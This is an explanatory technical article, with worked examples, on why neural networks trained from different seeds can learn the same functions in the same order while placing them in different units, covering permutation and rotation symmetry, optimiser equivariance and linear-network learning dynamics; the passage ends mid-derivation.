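# Why neural networks can learn the same functions in the same order but in different units

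## What exactly are the two claims?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear operations, layer after layer. To set the weights, a training algorithm passes a small batch of examples through the network, measures the error of the outputs (the loss), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this thousands of times with new batches.

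The training software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the examples. A *seed* is the number that fixes both choices. A *run* is one complete training from one starting point and one data order, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights at one step of a run. "Across seeds" means across runs that differ only in these random choices. Some public model families come with the material for such comparisons. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models come to resolve ambiguous words, used nine seeds of a small language model, Pythia-14M, with 154 checkpoints for each, and examined whether the relevant parts of the network arose at similar times and in similar places.

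A *neuron* forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear operation to the result. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also contain *attention heads*, which move information from one position in a text to another. Each neuron and head has an address, such as layer 3, head 5. A *unit* is either of these, a labelled component that can carry a function. A *function* is a behaviour or computational role that an experimenter can test without naming the unit that performs it, such as "some head attends to the previous word." An *assignment* specifies which unit carries which function in a given run, as in "layer 3, head 5 attends to the previous word."

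The *onset* of a function is the training step at which it first passes a stated threshold, such as 80 per cent accuracy on a test. The *learning order* is the order in which functions reach onset, regardless of the exact steps. If one run acquires F at step 2,000 and G at step 5,000, and another acquires them at steps 3,000 and 9,000, the two runs have the same learning order. The order can depend on the threshold, because a function that starts early and improves slowly may pass 50 per cent before all the others and 90 per cent after them.

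With these words the two claims are short:

- The order claim: across seeds, the same functions appear in the same order.
- The unit claim: across seeds, the same units carry the same functions.

Neither claim implies the other, so there are four possible situations. In the table, "head 3.5" stands for layer 3, head 5.

| Does the order recur? | Do the units recur? | What an observer sees in two runs |
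|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both runs acquire F before G, with F in head 3.5 and G in head 4.1 each time. Notes on one run apply to the other. |
| Yes | No | Both runs acquire F before G, but F is in head 3.5 in one run and head 3.2 in the other. A timeline of abilities carries over and a list of heads does not. |
| No | Yes | F is always in head 3.5 and G in head 4.1, but one run acquires F first and the other G. |
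| No | No | Both runs may end with the same abilities, but they reach them by different routes and in different heads. |

The two claims together raise the question of why the learning order recurs while the units change. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports something close to this pattern. Across Pythia seeds, attention to the previous word developed along very similar trajectories, but the heads responsible for it varied considerably in position. This result covers the timing of only one function, so it doesn't show a learning order, which requires at least two.

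### A network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show how two runs can share a history and differ in their parts. Let the target be

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden units. It computes h = ReLU(W₁x) and then y = W₂h, so each unit has two incoming weights (a row of W₁) and one outgoing weight (an entry of W₂). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the incoming weights already have their final values and training changes only the outgoing ones. Run A learns the x₁ part first, in unit 1. Run B also learns the x₁ part first, but in unit 2.

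| Checkpoint | Run A, unit 1 | Run A, unit 2 | Run B, unit 1 | Run B, unit 2 | Output of either run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in (1, 0), out 0 | in (0, 1), out 0 | in (0, 1), out 0 | in (1, 0), out 0 | 0 |
| 1 | in (1, 0), out 2 | in (0, 1), out 0 | in (0, 1), out 0 | in (1, 0), out 2 | 2 ReLU(x₁) |
| 2 | in (1, 0), out 2 | in (0, 1), out 1 | in (0, 1), out 1 | in (1, 0), out 2 | 2 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) |

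For the input (3, 5), both runs output 0, then 6, then 11. They agree on every other input too, at every checkpoint, so their loss curves coincide and no test of behaviour can distinguish them. But switching off unit 1 at the last checkpoint makes run A output 5 on (3, 5) and run B output 6, because unit 1 computes the x₁ part in run A and the x₂ part in run B.

In real training the incoming weights change too, but the argument still holds as long as run B's weights at each checkpoint are run A's weights with the two units exchanged. Real runs from different seeds never match this exactly, so the order claim needs conditions on the data and the starting weights as well as the symmetry.

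### Permutation symmetry

Run B is run A with its hidden units relabelled. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the general definition: a symmetry is a transformation g of the weights θ for which f(gθ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x. *Permutation symmetry* is the case in which g reorders interchangeable units together with their connections. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write it out for one layer. Let P be a permutation matrix (a single 1 in each row and column, zeros elsewhere), let σ be the nonlinearity and let b hold the bias of each unit, a constant that it adds to its weighted sum. Then replace

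W₁ by PW₁, b by Pb, and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ.

The output becomes W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb). Because σ applies the same function to each unit separately, reordering the units before or after it gives the same result, so the output equals W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b). PᵀP is the identity matrix, so this is the original output, W₂σ(W₁x + b). In the two-unit example, P has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

A layer of n units can be relabelled in n! ways, which is 2 for two units and roughly 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 512. Ainsworth and colleagues put the total at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three 512-unit layers and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Training reaches one of these relabelled copies, and which one depends on chance.

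The symmetry applies only to hidden units, and only within a layer. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) permute each hidden layer separately but leave the input and output fixed, so the first pixel and the score for "cat" keep their positions in every run. Functions therefore have a common meaning across runs, because an experimenter defines them by inputs and outputs, even though unit labels have none. Permutations also cannot move a head from layer 2 to layer 5. The symmetry by itself makes a unit's index arbitrary, but layers can still be compared across runs, although Ainsworth and colleagues note that a network can sometimes move features between layers by other means.

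Other symmetries change the weights without changing the assignment. ReLU(cz) equals c ReLU(z) for any positive c, so doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged. The x₁ part of the example could have incoming weights (2, 0) and outgoing weight 1 and still be in the same unit.

Relabelling a network never changes the function it computes, but two networks can compute the same function without being relabellings of each other. Zhao and colleagues recount proofs that, under certain conditions, tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks have further redundancies. For example, a ReLU neuron with weight 0 outputs zero everywhere whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no reordering or rescaling turns one version into the other.

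### Rotation symmetry

Without the nonlinearity, y = W₂W₁x, and many more changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. Let R be any rotation matrix, which here means any square matrix with RᵀR = I, including reflections. Replacing W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂Rᵀ gives W₂RᵀRW₁x = W₂W₁x, the same output. This is called *rotation symmetry*. The new first matrix rotates the internal space, and the new second matrix undoes the rotation.

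In the linear version of the example, y = 2x₁ + x₂, the first internal coordinate is x₁ and the second is x₂. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates are 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and 0.71(x₁ + x₂), and the outgoing weights are 0.71 and 2.12. The input (3, 5) now produces the internal values −1.41 and 5.66, and the output is still 11. The value of x₁ now affects both coordinates instead of only the first.

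With ReLU restored, the same rotation changes the network's output. The input (0, 1) gives the internal values −0.71 and 0.71, ReLU sets the negative one to zero, and the output is 1.5 instead of the original network's 1. A pointwise nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. This ties the computation to individual axes, which makes a neuron a meaningful unit.

A rotation can change the value of any one coordinate, but it preserves the length of every internal vector and the angle between any two of them. The similarity between the network's responses to two inputs is therefore an *invariant quantity*, meaning that rotation does not change it.

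### Which parts of a transformer have which symmetry

A transformer contains both kinds of component. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result through another. The attention heads in a layer work in parallel, and their results add up. In each head, the query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on.

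| Part of the network | Changes that leave all outputs the same | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a layer | Any reordering | One shared pointwise nonlinearity. ReLU also permits positive rescaling of each neuron, tanh a sign flip. |
| Heads in a layer | Any reordering | The four matrices of a head move together. |
| Query-key space inside a head | Any invertible map, hence any rotation | Rotary position encodings permit only some of these maps. |
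| Value-output space inside a head | Any invertible map, hence any rotation | Position encodings impose no restriction. |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains folded into the weights | Any rotation | All layers share the same rotation. |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains in place | Any reordering, with a separate sign flip for each coordinate | The gains differ between coordinates. |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm in place | Any reordering, with one sign flip for the whole vector | All layers share the same reordering. |

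*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) derives most of these entries. The entries for the inside of a head follow from the fact that only two matrix products affect what a head does, query times key and value times output. Any change that cancels within a product has no effect, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses the two products as the standard description of a head. Rotary encodings mark a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the position, so a change of coordinates must also be compatible with those rotations. As *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out, scaling all of a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor is still compatible.

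The three entries for the residual stream differ only in the normalisation layers, which keep the size of the vectors under control. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation does not change that size, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. Most versions then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, the gain. If coordinate 1 has gain 0.8 and coordinate 2 has gain 1.3, a rotation that mixes the two gives different results before and after the gains are applied. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates first, and flipping the sign of a single coordinate changes that average.

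*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves the restrictions for normalisation layers left unchanged and tests them numerically. Permitted relabellings of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, changed the raw output scores by at most about 0.0001. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by more than 100.

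The restrictions apply to a particular way of writing the network down. Li and Shen multiply the gains into the weight matrices that follow and rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm on vectors with their mean subtracted. This recovers the full freedom to rotate without changing what the network computes.

### Why rotation is the more radical case

After a permutation, every unit still has exactly one counterpart. Neuron 5 of one run may be neuron 340 of another, and a complete list of pairs exists. After a rotation there is no such list, because coordinate 17 of one run corresponds to a mixture of all the coordinates of the other. A single direction that carried a function in one run spreads over hundreds or thousands of coordinates in the other. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction of length 1 has a component of about 1/√d along each coordinate, or roughly 0.03 for d = 1,280. The unit claim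 therefore cannot be stated in terms of coordinates for the residual stream. One can ask whether two runs contain matching directions, or matching similarities between inputs, but asking whether a function is in the same coordinate makes sense only after choosing a common set of axes.

The evidence on whether trained networks use this freedom is mixed so far. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared nine seeds of the language model Pythia-70m and found that their residual streams differ by a rotation that a statistical test could not distinguish from a uniformly random one. This is hard to reconcile fully with the results in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023). Randomly rotating a trained transformer changed its loss far less than the loss varies between seeds, as the symmetry predicts. But in a model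 of 200 million weights, 20 to 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 residual coordinates reached extreme values, which random directions would not produce. When a fixed random rotation was built into the network before training, it trained just as well and the extremes disappeared from the stream.

Their provisional explanation is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the computer stores the weights. If that is right, rotation symmetry holds exactly for a finished network but only approximately for the networks that training produces. Coordinate numbers would still not correspond between runs, because Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate. An extreme coordinate numbered 17 in one run could have its counterpart at 203, or any other number, in the next.

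## Why is the choice of units random?

For the choice of units to be random, training must update a network and its relabelled copy in the same way, and the starting weights must be as likely as their relabelled copies. Ordinary training meets both conditions. Permutation symmetry, which means that a network and its relabelled copies compute the same function, is not enough to ensure that training reaches all the copies equally often. If a training program gave the first neuron of each layer a larger learning rate, for example, that neuron might well end up with the same function in run after run, even though relabelling the finished network would still leave its outputs unchanged.

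### From one update to a whole run

Let w be the list of all the weights, L(w) the loss on one batch, and g a permutation of hidden units together with their connections, so that gw is the relabelled network. The networks w and gw give the same output for every input, so L(gw) = L(w) for every w. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

gᵀ∇L(gw) = ∇L(w),

where ∇L, the gradient, lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight. Because g only reorders entries, gᵀ undoes it, and multiplying both sides by g leaves

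∇L(gw) = g∇L(w).

Relabelling the weights relabels the gradient in the same way. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the loss w₁² + w₂², whose gradient is (2, 4) at (1, 2) and (4, 2) at (2, 1).

Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Starting from the relabelled weights, one update gives

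gw − η∇L(gw) = gw − ηg∇L(w) = g(w − η∇L(w)).

Relabelling before the update therefore has the same result as relabelling after it. An update rule with this property is *equivariant* under g.

We can check this with the two-unit network for f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). As before, the incoming weights already have their final values and both outgoing weights start at 0. The batch is the single input (3, 5), whose target is 11, and the loss is half the squared error. Both runs output 0, so the error is −11, and the gradient for each outgoing weight is −11 times its unit's activity. In run A, where unit 1 reads x₁, the gradient is (−33, −55). In run B, where unit 1 reads x₂, it is (−55, −33). With η = 0.01, the outgoing weights become (0.33, 0.55) in run A and (0.55, 0.33) in run B. Both runs now output 3.74, and run B is still run A with its units exchanged.

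The same reasoning applies to every later update, as long as both networks receive the same batches. If T(w₀) denotes the weights that training reaches from the starting weights w₀ after a given number of steps, then T(gw₀) = gT(w₀).

As for the starting weights, training software usually draws all the weights of a layer independently from one distribution, so w₀ and gw₀ are equally probable. Let A be the set of weight settings in which unit 1 carries some function F, and let g exchange units 1 and 2, so that gA is the set in which unit 2 carries F. Then

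P(T(w₀) ∈ gA) = P(T(g⁻¹w₀) ∈ A) = P(T(w₀) ∈ A).

The first equality follows from equivariance and the second from the symmetry of the starting weights. So units 1 and 2 are equally likely to carry F. The number of steps was arbitrary, so this holds at every checkpoint.

Piven and colleagues prove the result in this form and list what it requires of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on random batches) and Adam. The loss on a batch and the stopping rule must not depend on how the units are labelled. Interchangeable weights must share settings such as the learning rate, and any running averages the optimiser keeps must start at zero. Different runs may use different training recipes, as long as each recipe meets these conditions.

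*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) plots the output weights of 10,000 trained checkpoints of a network with two hidden neurons. The main cluster of solutions appears twice, and swapping the two neurons turns one copy into the other.

In larger networks, no collection of runs could look this symmetric. Piven and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each network has (32!)², or about 7 × 10⁷⁰, relabelled copies, so the 10,000 runs contain a negligible fraction of them. The symmetry is a property of the probability distribution the runs are drawn from.

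### How much overlap chance produces

In a layer of n interchangeable units, some permutation takes any unit to any other, so if exactly one unit carries F in a given run, each has probability 1/n of being that unit. If k units carry F, each unit is one of them with probability k/n. The test for whether a unit carries F must not depend on how the units are numbered, because a rule such as "take the first head that scores above 0.5" would favour low-numbered heads even if training did not.

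Now take two independent runs with k₁ and k₂ carriers. A given label belongs to a carrier in both runs with probability (k₁/n)(k₂/n). Adding this up over the n labels gives the *chance overlap*, the average number of labels that the runs share:

n × (k₁/n) × (k₂/n) = k₁k₂/n.

Suppose a layer has 8 heads and 2 of them carry F in each run. The chance overlap is 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.5 heads. Given the two carriers in one run, the other run has 28 possible pairs of carriers:

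| Shared heads | Pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 54% |
| 1 | 12 | 43% |
| 2 | 1 | 4% |

So one shared head in a single comparison is an unremarkable result. Even a complete match would turn up about once in 28 comparisons.

The n in the formula is the size of the layer, since heads in different layers are not interchangeable. Suppose the same network has 6 layers of 8 heads, and F always appears in layer 2. The correct chance overlap is still 0.5. An experimenter who treated all 48 heads as interchangeable would calculate 2 × 2 / 48 ≈ 0.08 and find six times as much overlap as expected. The excess would be real, but it would come entirely from F always appearing in layer 2, so it would not be evidence that F tends to appear in a particular head within that layer. If carriers occur in several layers, the expected overlap is the sum of k₁k₂/n over those layers, with k₁, k₂ and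 n counted separately in each.

The positions of functions in the same layer are not independent, because a permutation moves all of them at once. If F and G always occupy different heads in a layer of 8, the probability that two runs have F in the same head is 1/8. Given that match, the probability that G also matches is 1/7, because one head is already taken. If one head always carries both functions, a match on F guarantees a match on G, so the two matches are a single coincidence.

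### What "random" means here

Once the seed is fixed, the run is deterministic (apart from small rounding differences on some hardware), and so is which unit learns which function. The initial weights help decide this. Suppose unit 1 of the small network starts with incoming weights (0.9, 0.1) and unit 2 with (0.2, 0.8). Unit 1 already responds mostly to x₁, so someone who saw these weights could reasonably expect it to learn the x₁ part. The probability of 1/n applies before anyone has looked at the weights, because a start with the two rows exchanged was just as likely.

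Equivariance also shows why differences between initial weights matter. If two units start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, exchanging them changes nothing, so gw₀ = w₀. Then gT(w₀) = T(gw₀) = T(w₀), and the two units are still identical after training. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) give an example in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*. If a network a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x) starts with a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) preserves both equalities for any dataset and any smooth (analytic) loss function. Units can take on different roles only if something distinguishes them, and in ordinary training that is mainly the random starting weights. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step, can also distinguish them, because it sometimes switches off only one of two identical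 units.

The choice of units is therefore random only in the sense that, across seeds, each assignment of functions to units is as likely as any relabelled version of it. Assignments that differ by more than how the units are labelled can have different probabilities. For example, functions F and G might share a unit in 90 per cent of runs, but that unit is equally likely to be any unit in the layer.

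The chance-overlap formula does not apply to two runs that start from the same initial weights, such as runs that differ only in data order. Each run's assignment is still uniform, since the shared starting point was itself drawn at random, but the two assignments are no longer independent. If the data order were also the same, the runs would be identical, and in the example with 8 heads they would share 2 carriers instead of 0.5. With different data orders, the overlap could be anywhere between chance and complete agreement, and the symmetry argument cannot predict it. The same is true of fine-tuned copies of one model. Piven and colleagues describe how researchers who train one network to generate the weights of others have largely avoided the problem of arbitrary unit order by collecting their examples from a common base model or from successive checkpoints of one run.

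The formula is the same when networks share a data order but start from independent weights, because the argument holds separately for each data order.

### Why rotations depend on the optimiser

The derivation of ∇L(gw) = g∇L(w) used only one property of g, that gᵀ is its inverse. Rotations also have this property, so gradient descent commutes with any rotation that leaves the loss unchanged. One example is a rotation of the residual stream, if the normalisation layers meet certain conditions.

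The starting weights now have to meet a stricter condition, that rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent Gaussian weights with equal variance meet it because their joint probability density depends only on the length of the weight vector, which a rotation preserves. Independent uniform weights fail it. The possible values of two weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees moves its corner (1, 1) to about (0, 1.41), which the original draw never produces. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs maps the square onto itself.

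Gradient descent from Gaussian weights is symmetric under both permutations and rotations. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) applies the rotation argument to a whole transformer, noting that two copies related by a rotation of their internal space produce the same outputs at every step of SGD if they receive the same data in the same order. This does not hold when they are trained with Adam.

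Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the square of its gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies by the learning rate. At the first step, after a standard correction for starting from zero, the averages equal the gradient and its square. Each weight's gradient is therefore divided by its own absolute value, so the step is +1 or −1 times the learning rate. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. For example, a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step of (1, 1), in units of the learning rate and ignoring the minus sign of descent. The table compares changing the gradient before Adam processes it with changing Adam's step afterwards.

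| Change | Changed gradient | Adam's step from it | Original step (1, 1), then changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the coordinates | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Flip the first sign | (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The last two columns agree for the exchange and the sign flip but not for the rotation. With gradient descent, the step would be (1.41, 2.83) whether the rotation came before or after it.

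Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains that Adam does not commute with rotations because it squares each coordinate of the gradient separately. Reordering the coordinates only reorders their squares, and flipping signs leaves the squares unchanged, but a general rotation mixes coordinates, so squaring before the rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. By the same test, momentum, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared scale for all coordinates commute with rotations, while RMSProp, Lion, signSGD and Adafactor do not.

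Singh also compared pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Adam's first step separated the two about ten thousand times more than it separated a pair that differed only by a tiny numerical perturbation. At the end of training, the query-key products of the rotated pair differed by 56 per cent in relative size. These products do not depend on the choice of internal axes, so the heads differed in what they computed and not only in their coordinates.

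There is also evidence that the axes help Adam. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that randomly rotating the coordinates in which Adam works made training worse for both a 124-million-weight language model and a 22-million-weight image transformer. Rotating each layer separately did less damage than rotating all the weights together. These rotations are not symmetries of the network, so the result concerns Adam's dependence on axes in general.

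The choice of optimiser affects this argument for the residual stream but not for neurons, because rotation is not a symmetry of neurons. Gradient descent from Gaussian weights makes every rotated version of a trained stream equally likely. Adam from the same weights guarantees this only for reorderings of the stream's coordinates and for whichever sign flips the normalisation layers permit. Symmetry alone therefore cannot explain a uniformly random rotation between language models trained with Adam, such as the one McCann reported for Pythia, which remains an empirical finding about those runs.

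The guarantee that still holds under Adam also determines the average similarity expected by chance between directions from different runs. Suppose each run represents F as a direction of length 1 in a d-dimensional space, and all reorderings and independent sign flips of the coordinates are equally likely. The cosine between the directions from two independent runs then averages 0, and its square averages 1/d, just as for directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. But the distribution of cosines can be very different. For example, if each run used a single coordinate for F, the cosine would be 1 or −1 for one pair of runs in d on average, and 0 for the rest.

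### Why a symmetry of the loss is not enough

Rescaling shows most clearly that a symmetry of the network lasts through training only if the optimiser's updates preserve it. Multiplying one weight matrix by c and dividing its partner by c can be a symmetry, but unlike a rotation, it changes the gradients in the opposite way to the weights, dividing the first matrix's gradient by c and multiplying the second's by c. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, uses the loss (ab)²/2, which depends on two weights only through their product. At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1). At (2, 0.5), where the product is the same, it is (0.5, 2). A gradient descent step with η = 0.1 takes the first pair to (0.9, 0.9), with product 0.81, and the second to (1.95, 0.3), with product 0.585, so the two networks compute different functions after a single step.

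Adam moves every weight in both pairs by 0.1, giving products of 0.81 and 0.76, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. To keep the pairs equivalent, an optimiser would have to take steps c times larger for the matrix whose gradients are c times smaller. Kim proves that gradient descent, AdamW (Adam with a separate term that shrinks the weights) and Lion don't do this when they use one learning rate. The effect can be large in practice. Rescaling the matrix pairs of a 123.8-million-weight model at a checkpoint had almost no immediate effect on its validation loss. But after further training, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 3.78 points higher than that of the model trained without rescaling.

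This failure does not affect which unit learns which function, because rescaling never moves a function from one neuron to another. But it does mean that the scale of a unit's weights is not random in the same sense as its label. Laurent and colleagues show that permuted copies of a solution are equally probable and note that they have no such result for rescaled copies. One reason is that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, changes when units are rescaled but not when they are reordered.

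### What makes units distinguishable

The argument so far assumes that the units are interchangeable, but several features of a network can prevent this, most commonly its division into layers. The argument doesn't determine which layer carries F, so it could be layer 2 in every run, or layer 2 in half the runs and layer 3 in the others.

Connections to particular inputs or outputs have a similar effect inside a single layer. Suppose units 1 to 4 receive only the left half of an image and units 5 to 8 only the right half. A detector for something on the left will always be among units 1 to 4, so n is 4 instead of 8. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, the filters of a layer (its channels) are interchangeable, but the positions within a filter are not, because each reads a specific neighbouring pixel.

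Any operation that depends on a unit's number also breaks the symmetry. Piven and colleagues give the example of a fixed dropout mask, under which only the permutations that leave the mask unchanged remain symmetries. Ordinary dropout keeps the probabilities symmetric because it draws a new mask at each step, and every mask is as likely as its relabelled copy. Less obviously, rotary position encodings make the pairs of query and key coordinates within a head distinguishable, because they rotate each pair at its own fixed speed. The heads remain interchangeable if they all use the same speeds.

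Some restrictions on relabelling do not change the chance overlap. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of key and value matrices. With 8 heads in 2 groups of 4, we can reorder the heads within each group and swap the two groups, which gives 4! × 4! × 2 = 1,152 relabellings instead of 40,320. Any head can still take the place of any other, so each is equally likely to carry F, and k₁k₂/n still holds. But no permissible relabelling can move two heads from the same group into different groups, so the 28 pairs in the earlier example need not be equally likely, and the probabilities of 54, 43 and 4 per cent no longer follow.

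### Hidden units and input coordinates

Some of the best-known proofs about equivariant training concern symmetries of the input coordinates instead. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that rotating every training and test input in the same way leaves the probabilities of the predictions unchanged if a change to the weights can compensate for the rotation, the update rule commutes with the two changes made together, and the initial weights are as likely as their changed copies. Like the proof for hidden units, this one goes step by step through training. Fully connected networks trained by gradient descent from Gaussian weights meet the conditions for all rotations, but with Adam the conditions again hold only for reorderings and sign flips. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022)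 gives the corresponding requirements for the first layer's initial weights: independent draws from one distribution for reorderings, a distribution symmetric about zero for sign flips, and a Gaussian for rotations. If connections also carry the input past the first layer, only the reordering symmetry remains.

The theorem's conditions for exchanging inputs look almost identical to those for exchanging hidden units, but the conclusions differ. Exchanging the two hidden units of the small network does not change the task, so training on 2 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) can end with the x₁ part in either unit. Exchanging the two inputs changes the task to 2 ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁). In that case, the theorem implies that the two tasks are equally hard to learn, but not that the choice between x₁ and x₂ is random. In every successful run on the original task, x₁ receives the larger coefficient because the data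 determine the role of each input.

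## Why can the order be the same in every run?

Two runs learn the same functions in the same order if they receive the same batches and their starting weights differ only in how the hidden units are ordered. Two random seeds almost never produce starting weights that match in this way. For example, suppose the outgoing weights of a two-unit layer start at (0.01, 0.03) in one run and at (0.02, 0.05) in another. Swapping the units in the first run gives (0.03, 0.01), which still doesn't match the second run.

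Each set of starting weights therefore belongs to a family made up of itself and all its relabelled copies. For the order to recur across seeds, training must proceed similarly in different families. Whether it does depends on the data and the size of the starting weights, because symmetry doesn't ensure it. Linear networks are the simplest example of how this can happen, because their training equations have an exact solution.

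### A linear network in which the choice of units cancels

Take the network y = W₂W₁x with the squared error as its loss. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved its training for *whitened* inputs, which means that the input coordinates all have the same size on average and are uncorrelated with each other. The network then depends on the data only through one matrix, the average of yxᵀ over the training examples, which records how strongly each output goes with each input. Call it C. The singular value decomposition writes it as

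C = USVᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1, and S is a diagonal matrix of strengths s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … . Each strength belongs to a *mode*, a pattern in the input (a column of V) that goes with a pattern in the output (a column of U). In data about living things, for instance, one mode might connect the inputs that separate animals from plants with the outputs that differ between them. The modes play the part of functions here, since an experimenter can find them from the data without naming a hidden unit.

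With very small steps, gradient descent follows the equations

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ,

where the time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Suppose the starting weights have the form

W₁ = R√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Rᵀ.

Here A is a diagonal matrix of small positive numbers and R is any rotation of the hidden space. The weights are *balanced*, meaning that each mode is equally large in both layers. Multiplying the layers gives W₂W₁ = U√A RᵀR√A Vᵀ = UAVᵀ, so R cancels and each diagonal entry a of A is the current strength of one mode in the network.

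The remaining error is C − W₂W₁ = U(S − A)Vᵀ. Putting this into the first equation gives

dW₁/dt = R√A(S − A)Vᵀ.

The right-hand side has the same R and V as W₁ itself, so training changes only the entries of √A. For one mode, √a grows at the rate √a(s − a), and a therefore grows at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Each mode has its own equation, which contains neither R nor any other mode. A small a first grows exponentially at the rate 2s and then levels off at s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half its final strength at the time

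ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

| Starting strength a₀ | Time to half strength, s = 3 | Time to half strength, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| 0.002 | 1.22 | 3.11 |

Doubling the starting strength makes both onsets about a tenth earlier without changing their order. The order is hard to reverse because a₀ enters only through a logarithm, while s divides the whole expression. If the strong mode starts at 0.001, the weak one has to start above 0.065, 65 times higher, to reach half strength first. If the strong mode starts at 0.000001, the weak one has to start about 6,900 times higher. Smaller starting weights therefore make the order harder to reverse, as long as the two modes start at comparable sizes.

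To see what R does, suppose C has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first mode then maps input 1 to output 1, and the second maps input 2 to output 2. The table gives the weights at the end of training for two choices of R.

| | R leaves the hidden space alone | R rotates it by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, incoming weights | (1.73, 0) | (1.22, −0.71) |
| Unit 1, outgoing weights | (1.73, 0) | (1.22, −0.71) |
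| Unit 2, incoming weights | (0, 1) | (1.22, 0.71) |
| Unit 2, outgoing weights | (0, 1) | (1.22, 0.71) |
| Output for the input (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

Switching off unit 1 removes the first mode completely in one network, but in the other it halves both modes and mixes them. The two networks still have identical learning curves. If both modes start at a strength of 0.001, the strong one reaches half its final strength at time 1.33 and the weak one at 3.45.

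### Starting from ordinary random weights

Ordinary random weights don't have the form R√A Vᵀ, because their directions have no relation to the modes, so the modes interfere with each other at first. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters with 32 input patterns and outputs that followed a branching tree, like a family tree of species. They trained linear and tanh networks from small random weights and followed seven modes of different strengths. The formula was a reasonable approximation to the learning curves in both cases. They also measured how far the half-learning times lagged behind the prediction over 100 random starts, and attributed the delay to competition between modes and to the nonlinearity. They warned that the good agreement for tanh networks probably depends on the task.

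The hidden labels drop out for random starts as well, and this takes only a few lines to show. Let E stand for the error C − W₂W₁. By the product rule, W₂W₁ changes at the rate

E(W₁ᵀW₁) + (W₂W₂ᵀ)E.

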